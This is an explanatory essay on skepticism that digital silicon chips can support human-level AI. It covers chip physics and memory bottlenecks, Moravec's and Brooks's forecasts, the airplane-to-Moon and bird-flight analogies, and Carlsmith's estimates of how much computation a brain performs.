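# Skepticism that current semiconductor technology can reach human-level machine intelligence

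## What exactly do the skeptics doubt, and what must a reader know about chips?

Nearly all artificial intelligence runs on digital silicon chips. Some researchers think these chips cannot support human-level machine intelligence, meaning the ability to do what a competent human can do, no matter how far engineers refine them. They think it will require different hardware, perhaps hardware that nobody yet knows how to build. Others think existing chips, or somewhat better ones, are powerful enough, and that the missing parts are programs, data and money.

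Skeptics make three different claims. The broadest is that no digital machine, however large or fast, could match a human mind even in principle. Skeptics who make the physical claim accept that such a machine is possible in principle but deny that anyone can build chips powerful enough. Those who make the economic claim accept that the chips can be built and deny only that the result would ever be cheap enough to matter. People can argue about the first claim without knowing what a transistor is. The physical claim depends on measurements of chips and brains. The economic claim depends on prices, so whether it is true can change from one decade to the next.

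Most hardware skeptics make the physical or the economic claim. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018), Koichi Takahashi assumes that a system computationally identical to the brain's neural connections would have the brain's abilities, and on that assumption nothing forbids a machine mind. Takahashi then compares the least energy that physics allows per calculation with the energy a brain uses, and concludes that no physical law rules out an ordinary commercial device with as much computing power as a brain. This leaves open whether anyone could develop the technology at a realistic cost. Skeptics can also still doubt current technology, because a device that the laws of nature permit may be impossible to make with present transistors.

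The physical and economic claims can also run together. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist whose essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) makes the most explicit physical case, argues that each further gain costs exponentially more, until the cost itself amounts to a physical barrier. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the commoner name for roughly the same goal.)

### Three things called "architecture"

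Skeptics often say that AI needs "a new architecture", which can mean three things. The first is a new device to replace the CMOS transistor, the switch in nearly all digital chips. The second is a new hardware architecture, which arranges the computing and memory parts differently but may still use ordinary transistors. The third is a new model architecture, a different design for the program that learns. The transformer, the design behind most language models, is a model architecture, and a successor to it could run on the chips already in data centres.

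Naresh Shanbhag, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, wants a new hardware architecture. He and others proposed bringing computing and memory closer together by adding functions to the memory, the IEEE Signal Processing Society reported. The chip in IBM Research's *The hardware behind analog AI* changes the memory device as well as the architecture. It stores a neural network's numbers in phase-change memory, whose material switches between states of different electrical resistance, and computes in the same place.

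The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares present AI to airplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon, and predicts that no improvement to the "basic architecture of our current AI" will get there. The airplane engine in his comparison stands for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and he makes no argument about transistors. If a quite different learning program reached human level on existing chips, Brooks would have been right that the field had to invent something else, but the hardware skeptics would have been wrong.

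### From the transistor to the GPU

A transistor is an electrical switch in which a voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others. CMOS technology pairs transistors of two opposite types, so that one blocks when the other conducts and the pair draws very little current except while it switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Gates can be combined into circuits that do arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers that uses 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, for a total of 368 transistors.

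Working chips use far more than that. The H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, has 80 billion transistors. Ho and colleagues calculate that this is about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation the chip can do in one tick of its clock. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve such operations, that is still about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier needs.

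The H100 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, which mostly multiply long lists of numbers and add up the products. The numbers a network has learned are called its weights. The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

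A figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is how many bits represent each number. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, 4,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 33 trillion on 64-bit numbers. The chip's rated speed therefore varies about a thousandfold with precision, and so does any comparison between the chip and a brain.

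### One multiplication, there and back

Conventional computers store data in memory and do arithmetic in a separate processor. This design dates from 1945 and is named after the mathematician John von Neumann. A single multiplication illustrates its drawback.

Suppose a language model has to multiply one of its weights, a 16-bit number, by a value it has just computed. The weight is stored as sixteen tiny electric charges in DRAM, the main memory, which is on a separate chip. A circuit senses the charges and sends the bits along wires to the GPU. According to estimates collected by Ho and colleagues, this takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, or 80 for the whole number. Moving the bits across the GPU can take another 0.6 picojoules per bit, or about 10 in all. The weight then goes into a register, a very small store beside the arithmetic circuits. The multiplication itself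 takes about 0.15 picojoules. The circuit adds the product to a running sum, and the finished sum goes to a store on the chip if the next step needs it soon, or back to DRAM if not.

By these figures, moving the data onto the chip took about six hundred times as much energy as the arithmetic. The ratio varies with the hardware. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives numbers for the newest stacked memory that work out to about 3 picojoules per bit. That lowers the ratio, but moving the data still takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

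Designers respond by using each number many times once it has arrived. According to a University of Pennsylvania lecture, small memories take less energy to read than large ones, so reusing a number from a register takes less energy than fetching it again. Moving data farther takes more time as well as more energy. Dettmers notes that larger caches, the stores on the processor chip itself, are slower than the smallest ones, even though the technology is the same, because the data has farther to travel.

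Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor. NVIDIA lists 19.2 trillion bytes a second for one Rubin GPU, which is about 38 trillion 4-bit numbers a second. The GPU can perform 35,000 trillion operations a second, so it must use each number in about 900 operations to keep all its arithmetic circuits busy.

Whether a chip can use a number that many times per fetch from memory depends on the task. Training produces a model from data. The program makes predictions about a vast quantity of text and adjusts its weights when the predictions are wrong. It processes many words at once, so it uses each weight many times per fetch. Inference means running the finished model. A language model generates one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, the chip then does one multiplication and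 one addition with each weight per token, when it could do 900 operations. Serving many users together raises the count, which is one reason companies do it.

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, therefore treat memory as the main obstacle in text generation and extra arithmetic capacity as easy to add. They also report that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. This makes a record FLOP/s figure a poor guide to how fast a model will generate text.

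### What counts as human level

Dettmers believes that AGI will never happen. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said in 2026 that it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Both know the chips well, and much of their disagreement comes from defining AGI differently.

One choice in defining human-level intelligence is whether to include physical work. Dettmers includes it, arguing that physical tasks make up the largest economic sector, and complains that forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area leave it out. Including it makes the standard harder to meet, but does not obviously strengthen the case against silicon. The main obstacle to robots that Dettmers names is the expense of collecting data in the physical world, and a new kind of transistor would not make that data cheaper.

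A definition of human-level intelligence must also settle how many errors to allow. In an earlier forum comment, under the name tim_dettmers, Dettmers called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers" and defined it as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds as a competent human would. Under a looser standard, which allows such mistakes if the machine solves problems better than humans on average, Dettmers dropped the claim of impossibility and roughly accepted a colleague's forecast. The claim therefore depends heavily on requiring reliability, and someone would still have to show that unreliability comes from the hardware rather than the program or its training.

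Speed also matters, because a machine that takes a month to do an afternoon's work may count as human-level in ability but be useless as a worker. How fast a language model generates text depends largely on memory bandwidth.

Cost can move a forecast by more than a decade. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) judged that the largest existing supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and that those built ten years later would be more than powerful enough. But he didn't expect humanlike machines until the 2020s, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to do what any person can do. The machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

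### Moravec's forecast and the end of Dennard scaling

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from the retina, whose work robot vision programs had already begun to copy. A human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. The programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so by this estimate matching it takes 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 trillion bytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

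The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000. It depends on the assumptions that the rest of the brain computes about as much per unit of volume as the retina, and that efficient programs can reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do without simulating each neuron. If either assumption fails, the total could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The date rested on extrapolation. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest price per transistor, doubles about every two years. Moravec thought that computer performance was by then doubling every year, and he gave little weight to warnings that progress would end. He recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had predicted that stray atoms, heat and the wavelength of light would soon stop progress. Chips then improved faster than before,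 he said, often through methods that had been in laboratories for years. Anyone who now predicts the end of chip progress has to account for these failed predictions.

A few years after the forecast, one of the trends behind it ended. Until then, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage in proportion to its size, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by a given amount) times the square of the voltage. Halving every dimension and the voltage cuts that energy to an eighth. The transistors can also switch twice as fast, and four times as many fit in the same area, so each square millimetre gives off the same heat as before. If the voltage stays the same, the energy only halves, and each square millimetre gives off four times as much heat.

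Voltage did stop falling in step, because transistors leak too much current when it drops very low. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this difficulty made the power problem in chips worse. Sarah Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff* that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Course slides from Simon Fraser University show that the performance of ordinary processors grew by about 52 percent a year until around 2003, then by 23 percent, by 12 percent after 2011, and most recently by 3 or 4 percent.

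According to Constantin, the two trends behind Moore's law diverged in 2011, when the cost per transistor stopped falling but the number on a chip kept rising. NVIDIA reports 208 billion transistors for its Blackwell GPU and 336 billion for Rubin, the next generation. Designers could no longer make one processor much faster, so they put many side by side, which helps neural networks a great deal but does little for most ordinary programs.

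Rubin is a fair test of Moravec's forecast because it arrived in the decade he named. Its 16-bit rate is 40 times his figure for the brain, a wide margin even though an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same unit. Its memory of 288 billion bytes is about 1/350 of what Moravec thought a mind would need, and a full rack of 72 GPUs holds only a fifth. Both the chip and the rack sell for far more than $1,000.

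## What does the comparison with airplanes and the Moon show?

Moravec treated human-level intelligence as a matter of getting enough affordable computing power, but Brooks thinks today's AI methods will fall short however much power they get. He published the comparison with airplanes in a short blog post in December 2020. He wrote in the post that surveys of AI experts usually show him as an outlier who expects human-level intelligence to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person does.

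### From balloons to rockets

In the comparison, the AI research that began in 1956 corresponds to hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. The deep learning of around 2010 corresponds to the light, powerful engine that made powered flight possible.

Brooks expects current AI to have enormous effects, as airplanes did. They changed war within two decades, and they also changed mail, trade and holidays. He also expects the technology to improve. Only daredevils flew the airplanes of 1910, and no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or even 1920. He thinks today's deep learning will likewise come to look quaint and "woefully energy inefficient".

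Brooks, however, places human-level intelligence on the Moon. A hundred years of better airplanes would not get anyone there, because that requires a rocket, which shares some technology with an airplane but works on different principles. Nobody knows how deep "our gravity well" is either, by which Brooks means how hard human-level intelligence will be to reach even with the right sort of machine.

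He acknowledges that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". The comparison therefore explains his view without adding evidence for it. Any evidence would have to come from what he has seen in decades of work on AI and robots, which the post does not describe.

### What the hardware version has to add

In Brooks's post, the airplane stands for a way of building and training programs, not for a kind of chip. Only his remark about energy comes close to the subject of hardware. He makes it while describing how airplanes improved. It is not part of his explanation of why airplanes cannot reach the Moon, and even a very efficient airplane could not get there.

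An argument about hardware needs the further premise that any program able to match a competent human would require more computation, or a different kind of physical process, than CMOS chips could ever supply with acceptable power use and expense.

The premise needs some defense, because chips and programs are much less tied to each other than airplanes and their engines. Changing the pilot or flight plan doesn't turn an airplane into a rocket, but a general-purpose chip can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs based on ideas its designers never had, as happened with GPUs and neural networks.

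### Brooks's later forecasts

Brooks returned to the question of what might replace deep learning in a 2025 post, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which includes a prediction about neural computation. The artificial neuron in present networks multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a fixed range, a design researchers had worked out by 1960. Brooks expects academics to try systems "well beyond" it, and expects several candidates but no clear winner by 2036.

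Brooks (2026) gives financial reasons in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*: training a new language model costs billions of dollars and takes enough electricity to require major investment in generating it. The finished model's weights fill more than a terabyte of memory, which is too much for a phone or a cheap chip in a robot. Hardware skeptics make much the same complaints about cost and power. But Brooks wants to replace the model neuron, the way neurons form networks, and the learning method. A better version of any of these might run on existing chips.

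How far to trust such forecasts depends partly on Brooks's record, which he keeps himself. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic. In mid-2026 he graded seven more before their dates had passed. He counted six as correct and said he had been too optimistic in the seventh, which predicted that tourists would be making short flights into space more than once a week by 2026. That left 19 open, none due before 2030, according to his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

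This is a good record, but many of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so a delay of any length confirms them. Most are about when cars, robots and spacecraft will come into use, which tends to be later than their makers promise. Brooks concedes that he missed one fast-spreading technology, the Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years.

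The prediction closest to the analogy is hard to score. In 2018 Brooks expected a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea beforehand what it would be. Yet a large language model is a deep neural network, and the same scorecard describes these models as built on the older kind of network with many more layers. In the analogy, the advance of 2023 was a bigger engine on the same airplane. This fits his expectation that airplanes would become much better, but it is not evidence that the field has to invent something else.

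Some of Brooks's 2018 predictions are still open. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does no earlier than 2050. None of his predictions that year was about chips.

### Why an airplane cannot reach the Moon

Whether the analogy suits chips depends on what stops an airplane from reaching the Moon. A wing holds an airplane up by pushing air down, and its lift is proportional to the density of the air and to the square of the speed. Where the air is a hundred times thinner, the airplane has to fly ten times as fast to get the same lift. Flying faster can make up for thinner air up to a point. When a pilot took the X-2, an experimental rocket plane, to a height of 38 kilometres at 3,200 kilometres an hour, the wings still carried 98 percent of its weight.

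But flying faster also heats the aircraft. In 1956 the engineer Theodore von Kármán calculated that, with the materials of the time, an airplane's structure would fail above about 84 kilometres. Better materials might raise that limit, but they would not help with the rest of the trip. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and almost all of that distance is near vacuum, where a wing gives practically no lift at any speed.

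The engines fail for a similar reason. Propellers and jet engines push against air and use its oxygen to burn fuel. NASA explains that a rocket can produce thrust where there is no air because it carries its own oxidizer.

People could have worked out much of this before anyone built an airplane. In the seventeenth century, barometers carried up mountains had shown that air thins with height, and a machine that depends on air cannot fly where there is none. The comparison is persuasive because the reader already knows that an airplane cannot reach the Moon, however good it is.

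The known limits on chips are different. A transistor needs some energy to switch, and a signal needs some time to cross a chip, but these limits do not make computation impossible. If one chip is ten times too slow for a job, its owner can often use ten chips, whereas ten airplanes get no nearer to the Moon than one. (Chips that share a job must pass data to each other, and some jobs do not divide well, so ten chips are never quite ten times as fast as one.) Takahashi found no physical law against an ordinary device with as much computing power as a brain. A shortage of computing power would therefore first make the work very expensive.

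A hardware skeptic can answer that a high enough cost makes something impossible in practice. Dettmers argues roughly this, and the gravity well is the part of Brooks's post that fits the argument.

### How deep is the gravity well?

For planets of equal density, surface gravity grows in proportion to diameter. Brooks writes that if the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not get people into orbit, and that if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough.

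The rocket equation shows why size matters so much. A rocket has to lift the propellant it will burn later, which takes more propellant, which also has to be lifted. If v is the speed the rocket must gain and u is the speed of its exhaust, then

mass at launch ÷ mass at the end = e^(v/u), where e is about 2.718.

The best chemical propellants in use, hydrogen and oxygen, give an exhaust speed of up to about 4.4 kilometres a second. A rocket must reach 11.2 kilometres a second, the escape speed, to leave the Earth for good. Dividing 11.2 by 4.4 gives 2.55, and e^2.55 is about 13, so each tonne that escapes requires about 13 tonnes on the launch pad. At equal density, escape speed is proportional to a planet's diameter, so doubling the diameter doubles the exponent and squares the mass ratio.

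| Diameter (Earth = 1) | Escape speed (km/s) | Tonnes at launch per tonne that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 160 |
| 4 | 44.8 | 26,000 |

These figures leave out air drag and count the tanks and engines as part of what escapes. Real rockets therefore need more mass for each tonne of payload, though they save some by staging, or dropping empty tanks on the way up. The Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon weighed 68 tonnes for each tonne of payload, according to *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* (Hippke, 2018). Reaching orbit takes only about 70 percent of the speed needed to escape, so the same calculation gives lower ratios of about 6, 37 and 1,300.

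Even with an exact equation, people disagree about where chemical rockets stop being practical. Pomeroy's *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* reports a calculation by the astronaut Donald Pettit, who assumed that no rocket can be more than 96 percent propellant and concluded that the inhabitants of a planet 50 percent wider than the Earth could not leave it by chemical rocket. Hippke allows for staging and puts the limit at about ten times the Earth's mass. Near that limit, a mission like Apollo would need a rocket of around 400,000 tonnes, and cost makes anything bigger unrealistic. By this estimate, Brooks is too pessimistic about a planet twice as wide as the Earth, which has eight times its mass, but right about one four times as wide, which has 64 times its mass.

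The example does show that when costs grow exponentially, a modest error about the distance to the goal can determine whether a project looks expensive or absurd. If Dettmers is right that each gain in AI costs exponentially more, it matters a great deal whether human-level intelligence is one or four such gains away.

But the rocket equation is useful only because physicists can measure both of its inputs. There is no agreed figure for how much computation human-level intelligence needs, and Brooks presents admitting such ignorance as a virtue. He points out that two hundred years ago no one could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon. Yet he then considers only planets larger than the Earth. A planet half as wide would be fairly easy to leave, with a mass ratio for escape of less than 4. Since we don't know how much computation human-level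 intelligence needs, the amount could be small as well as large.

It is also hard to reconcile with the post's last line, which says that "we surely know" that winged aircraft will not reach the Moon. We do know this about real aircraft, because wings need air. The post offers no corresponding reason why deep learning will fall short of human-level intelligence, and it does not try to offer one for chips.

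### Climbing trees to reach the Moon

Brooks calls the analogy a more detailed version of the story that longer and longer ladders will not get us to the Moon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the Moon.

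Dreyfus distinguished two ways in which progress might run out. It might resemble acceleration toward the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last, or climbing a tree, which goes well until the tree ends. Dettmers's argument about rising costs is of the first kind, and Brooks's airplane is of the second. Rising costs should visibly slow progress. Progress toward a limit of the second kind can stay fast until it stops, so fast progress does little to refute someone who expects such a limit, at least until programs do something that was supposed to be out of reach.

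Dreyfus thought that everyday language, pattern recognition and games as complex as chess were out of reach for digital computers, because they required ways of handling information that those computers lacked. He believed significant progress in these areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He cited the engineer Claude Shannon's remark that the nervous system seems to mix digital and analogue signals. Dreyfus therefore doubted the hardware in a way that Brooks does not in his post.

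Dreyfus also had evidence. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the best-publicised chess program in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Dreyfus noted that a few years earlier, a flight to the Moon had been science fiction, while a machine that could read any printed page was supposedly imminent. By 1965 the Moon project was well underway, but there was still no sign of the reading machine.

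Ordinary phones can now read print. Digital computers have also mastered chess and Go, and they can translate between hundreds of languages. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists these three abilities among the things that proved relatively easy for machines. Computers gained them through new programs and much faster digital chips. So the most explicit early claim that certain tasks needed a different kind of computer was wrong about several of the tasks it named. A modern skeptic may have better reasons than Dreyfus had, but needs to explain why the obstacle this time is the hardware.

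Feigenbaum and Feldman had pointed out that no one had proved that machines could not reach human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have said the same about turning lead into gold, and that one should look at the promises and the results instead. He was right that the lack of a proof did not make success likely, but the results have since gone against him on chess, translation and reading print.

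Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the argument under the name "first-step fallacy", which the linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had coined. The fallacy is the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. People had called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step, later said the same of IBM's question-answering system Watson, and then called the language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

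Mitchell identifies common sense as the unexpected obstacle, and she leaves open whether larger networks and more data could supply it. She makes no claim about chips. The fallacy is real, because progress on one task does not guarantee success on all the others. But that does not mean a particular improvement brings human-level intelligence no closer. Showing that would require independent knowledge of how far away human-level intelligence is and how far the current approach can go.

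A comment under Brooks's post raises a different difficulty. The space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, but the commenter expects useful machines and "interesting fragments of minds" between today's AI and a human mind. The commenter argues that believing a mind must come all at once or not at all is close to believing in a magic vital force. People once thought living matter needed such a force, but then chemists learned to make the molecules of living things bit by bit. Another passage in the comments adds that useful intermediate results might tempt people to keep building ladders, or might give them parts for the rocket.

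The objection is a good one if human-level intelligence means being able to do what a competent human can do. A machine can have some of those many abilities without the rest, whereas an airplane either reaches the Moon or does not. The missing abilities may still be by far the hardest, as Bar-Hillel found in machine translation, where the problems solved early on were "many but just the simplest ones".

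### Planes that do not copy birds

The other side also uses flight as an analogy. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a debate about flying machines in the late 1800s. An optimist argues that birds fly with wings and muscles, so a winged machine should fly once its engine is strong and light enough. A doubter lists what nobody understands about birds, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping and how they steer without crashing. These gaps in knowledge were real, but they hardly affected the date of the first powered flight. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures on engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight.

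By the same reasoning, the size of the network and the amount of training matter most in AI, and both depend on computing power. The brain's complexity and energy efficiency are then poor evidence that human-level AI is hard to build, because evolution would have produced them anyway. A brain ten times as large would have used ten times the energy and made birth more difficult, so evolution favored cleverer designs that got the same abilities from a small brain. An engineer with a power station can use a cruder design. Kokotajlo argues that more power makes a working design easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. He grants that an engine a hundred times as powerful would not have saved Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine.

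He also describes what a sound objection would have to show. A skeptic who points to a property that brains have and present machines lack must show that AI cannot reach the goal without it, and that engineers will not find out how to provide it soon after machines match the brain in size and training. In the hardware case, the property might be very low energy use, or memory placed beside the computing parts. The skeptic would have to show that intelligence itself requires this property, and not merely that an animal which has to find its own food does. Airplanes, for example, fly even though they use energy so wastefully that a bird with the same handicap would soon die. The skeptic would also have to show that CMOS chips can neither provide the property nor make up for its absence.

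Kokotajlo rightly calls the precedent of flight weak evidence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence evolved once, which suggests that it may be harder to achieve. Fusion power supports the opposite conclusion from flight. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long they must confine it, but decades of better machines did not produce a power station. Someone reasoning from fusion instead of flight would have expected a long wait after the key numbers looked good.

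Kokotajlo and Brooks both begin with the first airplanes but disagree about what human-level intelligence corresponds to. Kokotajlo compares it to the first powered flight, which came when the engines were ready. Brooks thinks the equivalent of that flight has already happened in AI, and he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon landing. We cannot tell from the history of aviation which of them is right. Making progress requires estimating how much computation a brain does and comparing that with what chips can do.

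## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10^11 bits per second, which John von Neumann suggested in 1958, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a simulation that tracks the random behavior of single molecules. They differ so much mainly because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology affects what a person can do. Simulating every molecule takes vastly more arithmetic than simulating only the signals between cells.

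Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected these figures and tried to narrow the range. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. The estimates include the brain's part in physical work, such as a surgeon's control of her hands.

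He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right program, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. These are personal judgments, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures. For comparison, NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

### Enough is not the same as needed

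Carlsmith compares his question to asking how many bricks you need to build a bridge across the local river, when the only example you know is an old brick bridge nearby. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. A better design might need far fewer, but counting the bricks in the old bridge won't tell you how many. Similarly, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough for human abilities without showing that a machine needs that much.

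Hardware skeptics need to establish the minimum amount of computation that any program would need to do what a person does. Even a perfect measurement of the brain would not establish that minimum. However, Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the amount of computation the brain performs would be near the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

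He also assumes the machine has enough memory and memory bandwidth to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, which real chips often lack. His estimates include only the computation needed to run a finished program, not the much larger amount needed to train it.

### Counting spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals on branching fibers called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down another fiber, the axon, to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with learning.

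Carlsmith puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts spikes through synapses and allows some arithmetic for each. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If the average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses every second.

Many earlier estimates used a rate of around 100 spikes a second per neuron. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that rate as an average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. He estimated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes a second.

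In the simplest model, a spike through a synapse adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Low precision should be enough, since measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to reproduce this. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to leave room for other complications. His estimates therefore range from 10^13 FLOP/s (10^13 spikes per second at 1 FLOP each) to 10^17 FLOP/s (10^15 spikes per second at 100 FLOP each).

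The estimate must also cover learning. Under one classic rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each change takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. The method used to train artificial networks adds about as much computation as running them. Other changes are too rare to add much. In one study, adult mice lost and regrew only 3 to 5 percent of the spines on their dendrites in two weeks. Carlsmith therefore allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning too. That would at most double his high figure, which he gives only to the nearest power of ten. He still calls learning one of the largest uncertainties, because nobody knows how the brain does it.

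A model must also work out when each neuron fires, and here the choice of model changes the total enormously.

| Model of when a neuron fires | Arithmetic per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, as in artificial networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two short equations | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows currents through the membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
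| Deep network fitted to a detailed simulation of one neuron | about 10^7 FLOP every millisecond | 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10^10 FLOP every millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

The upper end of Carlsmith's range is based on the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and he suspects even this is more than a machine would need. Simple models have predicted real spikes with some success. One threshold model predicted about 90 percent of the spiking of a neuron in the visual pathway of a live animal, but a similar model predicted only 60 percent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. Since researchers rarely know what a given neuron contributes to behavior, they cannot say whether the spikes a model misses matter.

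The range also depends on doing arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith thinks a program could skip the idle moments. He adds nothing for slower signals, such as hormones and the activity of non-neuronal brain cells, which he expects to need little arithmetic by comparison.

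### Checking the count against other evidence

Moravec scaled up from the retina instead of counting spikes. Researchers have since learned that the retina detects more than edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Carlsmith scales both estimates up to the whole brain by mass, volume, energy use, or number of neurons or synapses. He gets 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 from the networks.

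The higher figures are some evidence that the count of spikes is too low. But part of the gap exists because Moravec estimated the computation needed to find edges and motion in an image, whereas the networks have to reproduce the exact output of living cells. The networks' size also reflects their designers' choices, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail.

Estimates based on the visual cortex are lower. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching them at this task takes around 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires deciding how much of the visual cortex the network replaces, which Carlsmith compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He tries several percentages, which he admits he made up, and gets totals between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17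 FLOP/s.

The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit on how much it can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, which would allow about 10^21 such operations a second. The limit isn't strict, because a brain could in principle compute without erasing many bits. But the physicists Carlsmith consulted mostly thought the brain's real capacity was well below this, since its warm, noisy cells release far more heat than the minimum.

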